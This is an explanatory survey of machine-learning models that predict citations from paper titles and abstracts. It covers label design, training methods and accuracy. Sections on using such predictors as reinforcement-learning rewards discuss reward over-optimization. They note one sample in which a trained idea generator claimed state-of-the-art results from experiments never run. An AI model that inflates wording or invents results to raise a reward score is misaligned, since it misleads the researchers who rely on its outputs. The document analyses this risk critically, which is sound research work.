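# Predicting citations from titles and abstracts, and what such predictors reward

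## Predicting citations from a title and abstract

A text-only citation predictor is a machine-learning model that uses a paper's title and abstract to estimate how many citations it will get. The input excludes author names, the journal and early citation counts, though some versions include the publication date. In *MIRAI*, Li and Jacobson (2026) built such a model from a collection of nearly 3 million papers on arXiv, the server where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before journal publication. For each paper, it gives an expected citation count one, two, three, four and five years after publication. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) instead use a model that picks which of two papers from the same field and period has more citations. In *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) use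 a model that sorts short descriptions of a research goal and an idea into five bands of yearly citations.

Many citation models use more than text. The prompt in *LLM4Impact* (2026), for example, includes a paper's venue, institution, authors and references along with its title and abstract. Such a model can do well partly by recognising a famous laboratory. Text-only predictors are similar to chatbots that grade research quality from an abstract. Those grades are not citation forecasts, but they are based on the same input, so findings about one are at least suggestive about the other.

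### Who wants the predictions

The obvious use of a citation predictor is to help people choose what to read when there are too many papers. Li and Jacobson note that arXiv received a record 30,045 submissions in March 2026. Citations, the usual guide to which papers matter, take years to accumulate, but a predictor can rank papers on the day they are published.

In 2022 the four UK higher education funding bodies commissioned a review of what software could contribute to the Research Excellence Framework (REF), the national exercise that grades university research and influences its funding. The review, *Artificial intelligence technologies to support research assessment* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2022), collects dozens of attempts to relate titles, abstracts and other features of papers to citation counts. *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*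 (Kousha and Thelwall, 2026) describes the practical advantage of abstracts, which are short and easy to obtain, while full texts are behind publisher restrictions and come in varied PDF layouts. But in *Large language models for post-publication research evaluation* (2026), models that had only abstract-level information struggled to separate finer grades of quality, with accuracy below 0.5 on the rating task.

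Since 2026, the newest users of citation predictors have been developers of idea generators, which are language models trained to propose research ideas, usually as a title and abstract. These developers need to score papers that nobody has written yet and that therefore have no citation record.

### A short history

In the earliest models, such as those of Fu and Aliferis (2008) and Ibáñez and colleagues (2009), researchers chose the features by hand. They fed words from the text, and often facts about the authors and the journal, into a regression or another classical method. Fronzetti Colladon, D'Angelo and Gloor (2020) still took this approach in *Predicting the future success of scientific publications*, measuring the length, sentiment and complexity of abstracts alongside the authors' collaboration networks. By then, encoders such as Google's BERT could turn a whole passage into an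 embedding, a long list of numbers that captures much of its meaning, and researchers could predict citations from that. In *From Words to Worth*, Zhao, Xing and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a large language model, training it further on some 12,000 titles and abstracts with impact scores. Tong and colleagues' 2026 judge model writes out its reasoning before it chooses between two papers. Li and Jacobson returned to embeddings the same year because large models cost far more to run and, on their reading of the literature, had gained little accuracy. Neural predictors are harder to inspect than the early models. A regression on hand-made features has a visible weight for abstract length, but finding out whether a neural predictor depends on length takes experiments, because its millions or billions of parameters are unlabelled.

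### Why citations stand in for worth

Citation counts exist for millions of papers, are free, and go back decades, so a model can train on work whose reception is already known. There is no comparable record of how good papers are. Tong and colleagues drew 720,341 labelled pairs from 2.1 million papers without asking anyone to judge a paper. By contrast, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) wanted to model individual researchers' preferences in *TIGER*, so two doctoral researchers each had to rate 2,000 ideas, and the ratings represented only their own taste.

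Sociologists of science have long disputed whether citations mean anything. Fronzetti Colladon and colleagues describe two positions. On the normative theory, which goes back to Robert Merton, a citation acknowledges an intellectual debt, so citation counts measure influence. Social constructivists reply that scientists build knowledge partly through money, politics and rhetoric, so a citation need not follow from what the cited paper contains. Fronzetti Colladon and colleagues also quote a narrative review by Bornmann and Daniel (2008), which concludes that non-scientific motives influence citing, but not so randomly that counts stop measuring impact. Tong and colleagues call citations a "community verdict", but Kale and colleagues' description of them as a "noisy but scalable proxy" seems more accurate.

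Citation counts are a noisy measure of how useful other researchers found a paper. They also depend on how many researchers work on the topic, since a crowded field produces more papers that could cite it. Papers are cited more when more people come across them, and presentation also affects the count. Well-known scientists have a further advantage because they attract attention that brings more attention. Developers of predictors can remove some of this noise by comparing papers only within a field and year. Tong and colleagues do this, but concede that no such matching removes every bias.

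Citation counts may hardly reflect some qualities that ought to matter. *Effect size and statistical power in the rodent fear conditioning literature*, a systematic review of experiments on fear learning in rodents, looked for correlations between citations and several marks of sound work, including statistical power and a score for protection against bias. None was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The review covers one narrow field, and linear correlation is a crude test for data as skewed as citation counts, but the result is a reason not to treat citations as a measure of rigour.

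Li and Jacobson are only partly right to argue that judging papers by their content is less open to the prestige of authors and journals than citation metrics are. A text-only predictor is given no author or journal names, but those names still affect the citation counts it learns to reproduce, and text can reveal a good deal about who wrote it. Kousha and Thelwall (in the 2026 paper) report an earlier finding that language models' quality scores varied with the first author's country even when the models had no information about it.

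### Surface, substance, promotion and spin

Substance here means what the research proposes or finds. A surface feature is a property of the text that a writer can change without changing the research, such as the length of the abstract, the number of promotional words, or a fashionable keyword added at the end. The distinction is not always sharp. For example, changing "we study" to "we present the first study of" alters no experiment but adds a factual claim, and a reader who learns that the claim is true learns something about the substance.

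Promotional language, or hype, consists of words that praise the work or stress its importance. *Scientific publications that use promotional language in the abstract receive more citations* (Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2025) counts it with a dictionary of 139 words such as "unprecedented" and "promising". The dictionary includes negative words like "alarming", since a frightening problem also makes a paper look important. The average abstract in *Science*, *Nature* and *PNAS* has about one and a half of these words out of 180. *Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts of Publications* (Millar, Batalo and Budgell, 2023) examined 2.4 million abstracts of research funded by the US National Institutes of Health and found that 133 of 139 promotional adjectives became more common between 1985 and 2020.

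The term "spin" comes from the study of medical reporting. *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results* (Boutron and colleagues, 2010) examined 72 trials whose main result was statistically nonsignificant. It defined spin as "specific reporting strategies, whatever their motive, to highlight that the experimental treatment is beneficial" despite that result, or to distract the reader from it. Under this definition, a report can contain spin even if its author didn't intend to mislead. *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature* defines the term more broadly, as any reporting practice that misleads readers into seeing results more favourably, such as dwelling on a significant secondary outcome while playing down a failed primary one. This report uses the term in the broad sense, to mean wording that makes work seem better supported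 or more important than it is.

Promotional language can be accurate, since some results are unprecedented, and an abstract can contain spin without using any promotional words. Recognising spin requires comparing the wording with the evidence, which a model cannot do if it is given only the abstract. Boutron and colleagues found spin in the conclusions of 58% of the abstracts and in 18% of the titles, compared with 50% of the conclusions in the main texts. A text-only predictor therefore works from a part of the paper where spin is common.

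A proposed idea can contain spin even though there is no evidence to compare it against. One sample from Kale and colleagues' trained generator, an idea for detecting faked faces in biometric systems, includes a claim of state-of-the-art performance on two benchmark datasets, though nobody had run the experiment. A single sample doesn't show how often this happens.

### Right about citations, wrong about worth

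In Stavrova and colleagues' data from over 130,000 abstracts, two additional promotional words in an abstract are associated with 9 to 14% more citations a year, depending on what else the statistical model takes into account. Suppose two groups obtain the same result by the same method, and their abstracts differ only in that one has two more promotional words. If the words themselves bring in the extra citations, a predictor is correct to give that paper a higher number, but the number is a wrong measure of the research, which is identical in both papers.

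A crude piece of bookkeeping helps to keep this straight. Write

$$\ln(1+C) = Q + W + Z + \varepsilon,$$

where $C$ is the citation count, $Q$ is the contribution of the substance, $W$ that of the wording, $Z$ that of topic size, visibility and author standing, and $\varepsilon$ is luck. (The real influences surely interact, so nothing hangs on the plus signs.) A builder who wants to find good research is after $Q$, but the training data contain only the total. Greater accuracy is no cure. If $W$ is real, a predictor that ignores it will be less accurate than one that includes it, so the ordinary business of improving the model brings the wording in.

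A predictor that responds to promotional language may be picking up real information. *Promotional Language and the Adoption of Innovative Ideas in Science* (Peng et al., 2024) found that the amount of promotional language in a grant proposal reflects how innovative the proposal is. Scientists may hype more when they have more to hype, in which case part of those 9 to 14% would belong to $Q$, with the promotional words as a symptom. This may be good enough for sorting papers by human authors. But the words are informative only as long as they go together with the substance, and a system that can easily add them to any paper breaks that connection.

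### Predictors as rewards

Some builders train idea generators by reinforcement learning. The model produces outputs, each output gets a score, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. For mathematics or computer code, the score can come from a checker that tests whether the answer is correct or the program passes its tests. Research ideas have no such checker, so builders use a reward model, a second model whose score serves as the training signal. The technique is familiar from chatbots, where the reward model learns from people's choices between answers. Tong and colleagues, and Kale and colleagues, instead use a citation predictor as the reward model.

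Both groups use versions of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several ideas for one prompt and reinforces those that score above the sample's average. This plausibly makes wording more important than it is among published papers. Ideas that one model writes for one prompt share a topic and have no authors, so much of $Z$ cancels out. If the ideas are also similar in substance, a small bonus for phrasing can determine which ones score above average. The danger is over-optimization, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure stalls or falls. Gu and colleagues warn that an idea generator may earn high rewards for polished descriptions, repackaged literature or claims of experiments that never happened.

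Three claims are easy to run together here:

1. Wording changes how often people cite a paper.
2. A predictor's score depends on wording.
3. A generator trained on the predictor exploits that dependence.

Testing the claim about people requires evidence about people, ideally from the same research published in two wordings. The ASCO Post's *Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome* reports a less direct test, in which 300 clinicians received a trial abstract with or without spin. Those who received the version with spin rated the treatment as more beneficial. Wording can therefore sway expert judgement, but rating a treatment is quite different from citing a paper. The evidence on citations themselves is mixed. *Spin in Published Reports of Tinnitus Randomized Controlled Trials* found no relation between spin and citation counts in 87 trials, but 95% of those trials had actual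 or potential spin, so very few were left for comparison.

Anyone with access to a predictor can test whether its score depends on wording by editing an abstract and scoring it again. Correlations between wording and scores are weaker evidence. Kousha and Thelwall found that abstracts with phrases claiming novelty got higher quality scores from ChatGPT in all four of the REF's subject groups, but they point out that the research behind those abstracts may have been more novel. A score can also depend on wording even if wording has no effect on citations ($W = 0$). If established authors happened to write in a certain style, a predictor would learn to reward that style.

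Neither published papers nor edited abstracts can establish that a generator will learn to exploit the predictor during training. Even if the predictor rewards certain phrasing, a brief training run might stop before the generator drifts towards it. Builders can also take countermeasures. Gu and colleagues, for example, have another model reword each idea neutrally before the reward model scores it. Tests with edited abstracts can also underestimate the risk. An experimenter who tries a few edits, such as adding "novel" or cutting a sentence, may find that the score barely moves, while reinforcement learning tries thousands of phrasings and keeps whatever raises the score, including ones that aren't on any list of promotional words.

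## Choosing what the model should predict

Before training a predictor, a builder has to turn each paper's citation record into a label. Citation totals are not comparable as they stand. Of two papers with sixty citations each, one may have collected them in three years and the other in fourteen, or one may belong to a field with a hundred times as many researchers. If the label doesn't correct for such differences, the model will learn to predict them, because an abstract names its topic and usually gives away its rough date. (Nobody wrote abstracts about fine-tuning large language models in 2012.)

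### Totals and fixed horizons

The crudest target is a paper's total citation count on the day the builder downloads the data. Older papers have had longer to collect citations, so a model can do well by recognising dated vocabulary, which is useless for judging new work.

The obvious remedy is to count over the same span for every paper. *LLM4Impact* uses

$$y_h = \ln(1 + c_h), \qquad h = 1, \dots, 5,$$

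where $c_h$ is the number of citations a paper has collected $h$ years after publication. Without the logarithm, a handful of famous papers would dominate the training error. With it, going from 10 to 20 citations counts for about as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. Adding 1 keeps uncited papers in the data, since zero has no logarithm.

A fixed horizon excludes recent papers. The 2 million papers in *LLM4Impact* stop at 2020, partly because each needs a full five years of citations. Shorter horizons allow newer papers but leave little variation to predict. When the same project counts citations over the first few months instead, about 90% of the training labels are zero.

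Even with a fixed horizon, citation counts still depend partly on publication date. The median paper in that dataset had 5 citations after five years if it was published in 2005–2017 and 6 if it was published in 2018–2020, a difference *LLM4Impact* attributes to the growing volume of research. A model can therefore still gain a little by guessing the date, though this now favors papers that sound newer. The label also still reflects differences between fields. *LLM4Impact* adjusts for both with a module in the model that rescales each prediction according to the paper's field and publication date.

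### Citations per month and per year

Another way to correct for age is to divide by it. Hull and Bihlo (2025), in *ForeCite*, took over 900,000 biomedical papers published between 2000 and 2024, with citation totals as of December 2024, and computed each paper's average monthly citation rate. They then took logarithms and standardized the result:

$$r = \frac{c}{m}, \qquad z = \frac{\log r - \mu}{\sigma},$$

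where $c$ is the total, $m$ is the paper's age in months, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the log rates in the training data. (A builder who copies this has to decide what to do with uncited papers, for instance by adding a small constant to $r$.) Their model reads whole articles and some journal metadata, but the label would work just as well with abstracts.

Kale and colleagues use citations per year. For computer science papers from 2010 to 2024, they divided each paper's citation count on 10 March 2026 by its age in years, $x = c/a$, and sorted the results into five bins with fixed thresholds. The last two columns below convert those thresholds into total citations for papers from March 2023 and March 2012.

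| Bin | Citations per year | Total at 3 years | Total at 14 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero / Very Low | $0 \le x \le 0.3223$ | 0 | 0–4 |
| Low | $0.3223 < x < 5$ | 1–14 | 5–69 |
| Medium | $5 \le x < 15$ | 15–44 | 70–209 |
| High | $15 \le x < 40$ | 45–119 | 210–559 |
| Very High | $x \ge 40$ | 120 or more | 560 or more |

With 60 citations each, the 2023 paper averages 20 a year and is labeled "High", while the 2012 paper averages 4.3 a year and is labeled "Low". A single citation lifts any paper younger than about 3.1 years out of the lowest bin, so recent papers in that bin have no citations.

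Dividing by age is the right correction only if citations arrive at a steady rate, and often they don't. Suppose a paper gets 20 citations a year for five years and then none, because the field has moved on or absorbed the result into textbooks. It is "High" at age five, with 20 citations a year, but "Medium" at fourteen, because the same 100 citations now average 7.1 a year. Late recognition causes the opposite error. Hull and Bihlo cite Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computability, which they say went almost uncited for decades.

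Kale and colleagues reduce this problem by sampling papers evenly across publication years and bins. If the five bins have the same proportions in every year, a model gains nothing from guessing the year alone. But this balancing doesn't correct the labels of individual papers or account for differences between fields. The thresholds are the same for every paper tagged as computer science, including interdisciplinary work. A paper on a subject with only a few dozen active researchers could hardly reach 40 citations a year however good it was, while an ordinary paper on a fashionable subject might. A model trained on these labels will therefore favour large fields and popular topics. Kale and colleagues list field norms among the influences that make citations an imperfect proxy.

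### Citations relative to a topic

The Topic Normalized Citation Success Index (TNCSI) compares a paper with others on its own topic. Its developers designed it for review articles, and Zhao and colleagues adapted it to ordinary papers. First, ChatGPT reads the title and abstract and writes a short topic phrase, such as "image inpainting". A search for that phrase in Semantic Scholar, a free database of academic papers, supplies 1,000 papers with their citation counts. The builder fits an exponential distribution to those counts and computes

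$$\text{TNCSI} = \int_0^{c} \lambda e^{-\lambda x}\,dx = 1 - e^{-\lambda c},$$

where $c$ is the paper's own count. The maximum-likelihood estimate of $\lambda$ is one divided by the average count of the retrieved papers, so the index depends only on how a paper's count compares with that average. A paper exactly at the average gets $1 - 1/e$, or about 0.63.

The original index counts all citations since publication, which favors older papers. Zhao and colleagues' variant, TNCSI_SP (for "same period"), keeps the formula but estimates $\lambda$ only from papers published within six months before or after the paper in question. This corrects for both age and topic, and unlike dividing by age, it doesn't assume citations arrive steadily.

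The index is meant to give the probability that a paper has more citations than another on the same topic. It does so only if citation counts follow an exponential distribution, in which a paper with the average number of citations outranks 63% of its peers. If a few highly cited papers pull the average far above the typical count, a paper at the average outranks well over 63%. The index still ranks papers correctly within a single topic and period, because more citations always mean a higher index, but values from two topics are comparable only if the citations in both are about equally skewed.

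The published examples show how much the index depends on the comparison group. YOLOX, a system for locating objects in images, had 2,651 citations and an index of 0.906. MobileBERT, a compact language model, had 665 citations but scored 0.963. Solving the formula gives an average of roughly 1,120 citations for YOLOX's comparison group and 200 for MobileBERT's. Zhao and colleagues suggest that object detection has more researchers and higher citation rates, which is plausible. But a paper on counting animals in herds, with 2 citations, scored 0.004. That implies its comparison group averaged around 500, which is hard to believe for such a small subject. Presumably the search returned well-known papers on neighbouring subjects, which would be the wrong comparison group.

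An abstract's wording can also affect the TNCSI label, because ChatGPT derives the topic phrase from the abstract. If ChatGPT writes "crowd counting", the paper may be compared with more highly cited papers than if it writes "livestock monitoring", even if the research is identical. Zhao and colleagues checked the phrases against human annotations for 251 papers. Their best prompt gave a normalized edit distance of 0.26, where 0 means identical strings. Some of those differences must be harmless rephrasings, but others could change the search results.

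Normalizing by topic changes the ranking of papers only moderately. *LLM4Impact* compares predictions for log citations with predictions for the original TNCSI and reports a rank correlation of about 0.81.

### Matched pairs

Tong and colleagues avoid putting papers from different fields on one scale. The two papers in each of their pairs come from the same arXiv subcategory and have similar publication dates. Since small differences in citations are mostly luck, they discard close pairs. With $c_{\text{hi}}$ and $c_{\text{lo}}$ for the higher and lower counts, a training pair must satisfy

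$$c_{\text{hi}} - c_{\text{lo}} \ge 8 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{c_{\text{hi}} - c_{\text{lo}}}{c_{\text{hi}}} \ge 0.3.$$

For the main test set, they raised the thresholds to 32 and 0.5. A pair with 40 and 25 citations, for example, differs by 15, or 37.5% of the larger count, so it qualifies for training but fails both conditions for testing. The test pairs are therefore easier than many training pairs, which matters when interpreting the model's accuracy.

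The absolute thresholds also make the selection uneven across fields. A paper with fewer than 8 citations can appear in the training data only as the less-cited paper in a pair, and in the main test set this applies to papers with fewer than 32. In fields where citations are sparse, few pairs have a wide enough gap. For a second test set of 2025 papers, Tong and colleagues kept the threshold of 32 in computer science and physics but had to lower it to 12 in mathematics, and still found only 104 mathematics pairs. In the training data, 83% of the pairs come from physics.

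A pair label discards the size of the difference in citations, so 40 against 25 gives the same label as 4,000 against 25. The label also depends on when the citations are counted. Tong and colleagues define a paper's potential impact as its expected citations over unlimited time, but the papers in a pair from late 2024 have had less than two years to collect citations, and the one behind may overtake the other later. They give the judge model both publication dates so it can allow for any remaining difference in age. When the judge compares generated ideas, they omit the dates and tell it to assume that both appeared at the same time.

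Matching by subcategory still leaves differences in popularity between narrower topics. ArXiv's computer vision category, for example, includes both object detection and herd counting. A model that picks the paper on the more popular topic will be right more often than not, even if it can't judge the research. Tong and colleagues concede that their categories are coarse, and they ran separate tests on pairs matched more closely by author or topic.

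Kale and colleagues object that such pairs compare papers with different research goals, which lets a model rely on topic popularity or on how the authors phrase their results. They give their own model a research goal with each idea. But each goal in their training data comes from one paper and has only one idea attached, so their model can also learn that some goals attract citations regardless of the idea.

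### Why normalization leaves wording in

Apply the earlier equation, with its terms for substance ($Q$), wording ($W$), circumstances such as topic size ($Z$) and luck ($\varepsilon$), to two papers $A$ and $B$. The difference between them is

$$\ln\frac{1 + C_A}{1 + C_B} = \Delta Q + \Delta W + \Delta Z + \Delta\varepsilon.$$

Matching by field and date shrinks $\Delta Z$ but not $\Delta W$. Two papers from the same subcategory and month can have abstracts that differ in length by a hundred words, and one abstract can describe its result as "unprecedented" while the other just reports it.

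Dividing by a field or year average removes only the wording habits that the whole group shares. Comparing papers within a year does prevent a model from inferring a paper's date from the long rise in promotional adjectives that Millar and colleagues found. But differences between abstracts of the same year remain, and they may make up a larger share of the label than before. Suppose wording accounts for 5% of the variation in log citations and circumstances for 40%, and that the two are independent. If normalization removes three quarters of the variation due to circumstances, wording accounts for 5/70 of what remains, or about 7%.

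Requiring a wide citation gap between the papers in a pair gives some protection against rewarding promotional wording. Tong's training filter requires the winner to have at least 43% more citations than the loser. Stavrova and colleagues found a 9 to 14% citation advantage for two extra promotional words. Even if that advantage were entirely causal and compounded at the same rate, an abstract would need about five to eight extra words to gain 43%, several times the number in an average abstract. Wording alone will therefore seldom decide a pair. But it can push pairs that were already close to the threshold over it, so over hundreds of thousands of pairs the winners will tend to have slightly more of whatever wording attracts citations. A model can learn this pattern even if wording decides few individual labels.

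A builder who wants to remove the effect of wording has to work on the text itself, for example by also matching papers on length and tone or by rewriting the input. Kale and colleagues rewrite it by having a language model extract the goal and idea without the empirical results. Zhao and colleagues instead use their ethics statement to ask researchers not to embellish titles and abstracts to raise the predicted impact, but their label does not make embellishment less effective.

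### When the abstract was written

A predictor is supposed to work on the day a paper appears, so it should be trained on each paper's original title and abstract. This is easy to get wrong because arXiv lets authors replace a paper at any time. Authors whose method has caught on might add to the abstract that the paper won an award or that other groups now use the method, or rewrite the opening around the one contribution that readers turned out to care about. The paper's later success has then shaped the text, and a model trained on it gets hints that it won't have for a new paper.

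*LLM4Impact* guards against this kind of leak in its citation data by setting each paper's own count to zero and the counts of the papers it cites to their values in the year of publication. But the abstracts come from a single, later snapshot of Semantic Scholar, so an abstract from 2010 may contain revisions made years afterwards. Tong and colleagues' records contain a title, abstract, publication date, subcategory and citation count for each paper, but no separate date for the abstract. The journal articles in Hull and Bihlo's data are probably safer, since journals rarely change an abstract after publication, though some may have circulated as preprints and changed in response to readers before the journal published them.

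We would need to compare early and late versions to know how much this matters. The leak is negligible if authors mostly fix typos, but it would be serious if authors revise successful papers more often or add more claims to them. It would also do more harm in an idea generator than in a reading list, because a predictor that had learned to associate "widely adopted" with high citation counts would give higher scores to proposals described the same way.

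ArXiv keeps earlier versions with their dates, so the simplest remedy is to train on the first version of each abstract. Builders who have only the latest text can use only papers with a single version, though this makes the sample less representative. If they must use a later version, they should count only citations made after its date. For new data, they can save each abstract on the day it appears and wait for the citations. To check a trained predictor, they can score the first and latest versions of the same papers. If the latest versions score consistently higher, and the difference is largest for papers that became highly cited, the training text probably contained information from after publication.

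## Training the predictor and reading its accuracy

Models that can learn to predict citations from labelled abstracts range from weighted word counts, which run on a laptop, to language models that write out their reasoning and take 128 data-centre GPUs to train. Much of the wide gap between their published accuracy figures comes from what text each model receives and how its developers scored it.

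### Word counts and embeddings

The oldest text models ignore word order and treat an abstract as a bag of words. A common weighting, TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), gives word $j$ the value

$$x_j = n_j \ln\frac{N}{N_j},$$

where $n_j$ is how often the word occurs in the abstract, $N$ is the number of abstracts in the collection, and $N_j$ is the number that contain the word. A word that occurs in every abstract gets zero, and a rare technical term gets a large value. A linear model then predicts

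$$\hat y = b + \sum_j w_j x_j,$$

and training picks the weights $w_j$ that make the squared error small. The builder can simply look up the weight for "unprecedented". The price is that "A outperforms B" and "B outperforms A" are the same input.

An embedding model replaces the word counts with the output of a pretrained language model. The language model splits the abstract into tokens (words or pieces of words) and, for each token, computes a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words. Averaging these lists gives one vector for the whole abstract, from which a linear model predicts citations. Only the linear model's weights need training. Abstracts that describe the same subject in different words get similar vectors, so the linear model can apply what it learned from one to the other, but its weights no longer correspond to particular words.

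*LLM4Impact* cites a comparison by Vital and colleagues (2025) in which GPT embeddings of abstracts identified highly cited papers and TF-IDF was competitive with them. TF-IDF is based on word counts, which contain little besides topic and vocabulary, so topic and vocabulary probably account for much of the embeddings' performance too.

### BERT, section by section

BERT can take in only 512 tokens, enough for a title and abstract but far too few for a full paper. In *CiMaTe*, Hirako, Sasano and Takeda (2024) therefore gave BERT each section separately, along with its heading. BERT produces one vector per section, a small network combines the vectors, and a final layer predicts the logarithm of one plus the paper's citation count after a year. They also trained BERT's own parameters, unlike predictors that use a frozen embedding model.

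Spearman's rank correlation measures accuracy by comparing the predicted order of the papers with the actual order. It is 1 if the orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. On computational linguistics papers, CiMaTe, which uses the full text, reached 0.436, while a BERT model that received only titles and abstracts reached 0.370. On biology preprints, the figures were 0.409 and 0.347. The full text improved the predictions, but titles and abstracts alone were enough to achieve most of the correlation.

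A predictor with a correlation of 0.37 is more useful for discarding papers than for finding the best ones. In computational linguistics, the top 5% of the title-and-abstract model's ranking contained 29% of the actual top 5% of papers, while the upper half contained 84% of the actual top 10%. These results come from a strict test in which Hirako and colleagues trained on five years of papers, tested on the following month's, and used only citation data that existed when the test papers appeared. They repeated this for twelve months and pooled the predictions.

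### Language models with a regression head

A language model normally computes a vector for the next token and uses it to choose a word. A regression head is a small network that turns this vector into a number instead. Zhao and colleagues put the title and abstract into a prompt asking for the paper's impact between 0 and 1, take the vector $h$ for the first token of the answer, and compute

$$\hat y = \sigma(\mathrm{MLP}(h)), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u}},$$

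where MLP is the small network and $\sigma$ squeezes its output into the range from 0 to 1. Training minimizes the squared difference from the paper's topic-normalized label. It adjusts the head and some small matrices added to the language model, a technique called LoRA, and leaves the original parameters alone. With Meta's Llama-3-8B, this took less than two hours on eight GPUs.

The resulting model, which other researchers call NAIP, has a mean absolute error of 0.216 on held-out papers, on a scale from 0 to 1. Because Zhao and colleagues selected papers so that the labels are evenly spread, predicting 0.5 for every paper would give an average error of about 0.25. The trained model's error is roughly 14% lower.

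Their other headline figure is an NDCG@20 of 0.901. This metric looks only at the 20 papers the model ranks highest. In its usual form it adds up

$$\mathrm{DCG} = \sum_{i=1}^{20} \frac{2^{y_i} - 1}{\log_2(i+1)},$$

where $y_i$ is the true label of the paper in position $i$, and divides by the sum for a perfect ranking. Papers near the top of the list count for more. With evenly spread labels, a random ranking would average about 0.44, because the mean of $2^y - 1$ is $1/\ln 2 - 1$. Several older methods in the same comparison scored between 0.147 and 0.201. Either they ranked papers worse than chance, once stripped of the author and journal data they were designed for, or the calculation differed from the usual one. In both cases they are a poor yardstick.

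The metric is also unstable. Replacing the squared-error loss with an absolute-error loss lowered NDCG from 0.901 to 0.831, and a plainer prompt lowered it to 0.849. Twenty papers out of a test set of about 1,200 are too few for fine comparisons.

Hull and Bihlo's ForeCite uses a simpler head, a single linear layer. They first trained this layer alone and then fine-tuned the language model along with it. Their best model, built on Alibaba's 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, reached a rank correlation of 0.826, which they present as a 27-point improvement over the previous best. But ForeCite reads whole articles, so this figure does not measure the accuracy of a predictor that reads only titles and abstracts. Hull and Bihlo tried removing the title or the abstract, but did not test a model that received only them.

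The correlation of 0.826 is also not comparable with CiMaTe's 0.436. The biomedical articles span 25 years, and a random split put articles from the same months into the training and test sets. The previous best, 0.556, came from a model that used peer reviews on a different collection. A correlation depends heavily on how varied the papers are, and a single year of preprints on one subject is probably harder to rank than 25 years of medical journal articles.

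Accuracy rose with more data and, less regularly, with larger models. Hull and Bihlo fitted a curve to this trend and estimated a correlation of 0.94 for a far larger model trained on their full collection. The curve is a hyperbolic tangent, which approaches 1 as its input grows. Using this curve assumes that enough scale would eliminate error, but citations depend partly on luck, which can't be predicted from text.

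### Prompting without training

The easiest method is to ask a chatbot. Zhao and colleagues describe an early attempt by de Winter (2024), who had ChatGPT-4 rate more than 2,000 abstracts from several perspectives. The ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.18 with citations, but above 0.4 with the number of readers on Mendeley, a reference manager. Perhaps a chatbot's ratings reflect what makes people save a paper more than what makes them cite it.

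Examples can help an untrained model. *Predicting The Scholarly Impact of Research Papers Using Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (Azad, Al Azher and colleagues, 2025) compared a plain prompt with one that also included the five most similar papers from a collection of 5,400. The models predicted each paper's citation percentile within its field and year, from 0 to 1. Adding the similar papers reduced Llama3-8b's mean absolute error from 0.227 to 0.182. With the plain prompt, two other models had errors above 0.31, so answering 0.5 every time would probably have been more accurate.

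Some of this improvement may come from taking a median rather than from the examples. Azad and colleagues describe taking the median of five answers as part of the retrieval method, and a median varies less than a single answer. Retrieval also made the prediction worse for more than a third of the papers.

### Training a judge by reinforcement learning

Tong and colleagues' judge model, Scientific Judge, compares two papers without scoring either. It reads their titles, abstracts and publication dates, then writes some reasoning followed by "A" or "B". The team trained versions of it from several open models on 720,341 matched pairs.

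Each training step uses GRPO, the method introduced earlier. The model answers the same question eight times. Answer $i$ gets the reward $r_i = 1$ if it names the more cited paper and 0 otherwise. The training program then computes an advantage for each answer:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_8)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_8)}.$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. It also caps the effect of each update and penalizes drift from the original model, to keep the model from changing too fast.

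Suppose six of the eight answers are right. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.433, so each right answer gets $+0.58$ and each wrong one $-1.73$. If only one is right, it gets $+2.65$. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every difference from the mean is zero and the pair affects training only through the drift penalty. Training therefore depends on pairs that the model gets right only some of the time.

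The reward depends only on the final letter, so Tong and colleagues do not need to collect examples of good reasoning. However, this also means the training does not reward sound arguments as such. It reinforces reasoning about a topic's popularity as much as reasoning about the method if both lead to the right letter.

### How far off the estimates are

*LLM4Impact* provides the largest common test, with 2 million papers. Its baselines include SciBERT (a version of BERT pretrained on scientific text) and NAIP with a 7-billion-parameter model. The full LLM4Impact system adds the citation graph, which links a paper to its references, authors and venue. The table gives the root-mean-square error in $\ln(1 + \text{citations})$, averaged over predictions for one to five years after publication.

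| Model | Papers from 2005–2017 | Papers from 2018–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| SciBERT | 0.839 | 0.904 |
| NAIP (7B) | 0.790 | 0.844 |
| LLM4Impact (7B) | 0.710 | 0.786 |
| Untrained models (0.6B–9B) | 1.64–2.05 | 1.73–2.07 |

These are natural logarithms, so an error of 0.790 corresponds to a factor of $e^{0.790} \approx 2.2$ in one plus the citation count. If NAIP predicts 9 citations, the typical range is 10/2.2 to 10 × 2.2, or about 3.5 to 21 citations after subtracting the one, though many papers fall outside it. The factor is 2.3 for SciBERT and 2.0 for the full system.

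Moving from a small encoder to a model with 7 billion parameters reduces the typical error from a factor of 2.3 to 2.2, a small gain for the extra computing. Li and Jacobson made the same complaint about large models when they returned to embeddings. All of these figures are hard to judge because the comparison doesn't include a baseline that predicts the same typical count for every paper. The untrained models, whose errors correspond to factors of 5 to 8, would probably do worse than this baseline. The largest of them had the largest error.

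Part of the full system's advantage comes from adjusting for how much different fields cite. Retraining *LLM4Impact* without the module that rescales predictions by field and date raised its error from 0.710 to 0.778, while retraining it without the citation graph raised the error only to 0.757. Rescaling by field and date does little to help a builder compare two papers from the same field and year.

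All three trained models did worse on papers from 2018–2020, which came out after the training period. Errors rose by about 7 to 8% for SciBERT and NAIP and by 11% for the full system, though it remained the most accurate. The increase was largest in computer science, the field where developers now most want to use these predictors as rewards.

### The right answer in both orders

Language models that compare two texts often favour the first or the second because of its position. Tong and colleagues therefore test each pair of papers in both orders and count it as correct only if the model picks the more cited paper both times. Random guessing scores 25% on this test. Always picking the first paper scores 0%, although it would score 50% if each pair were tested once, in random order.

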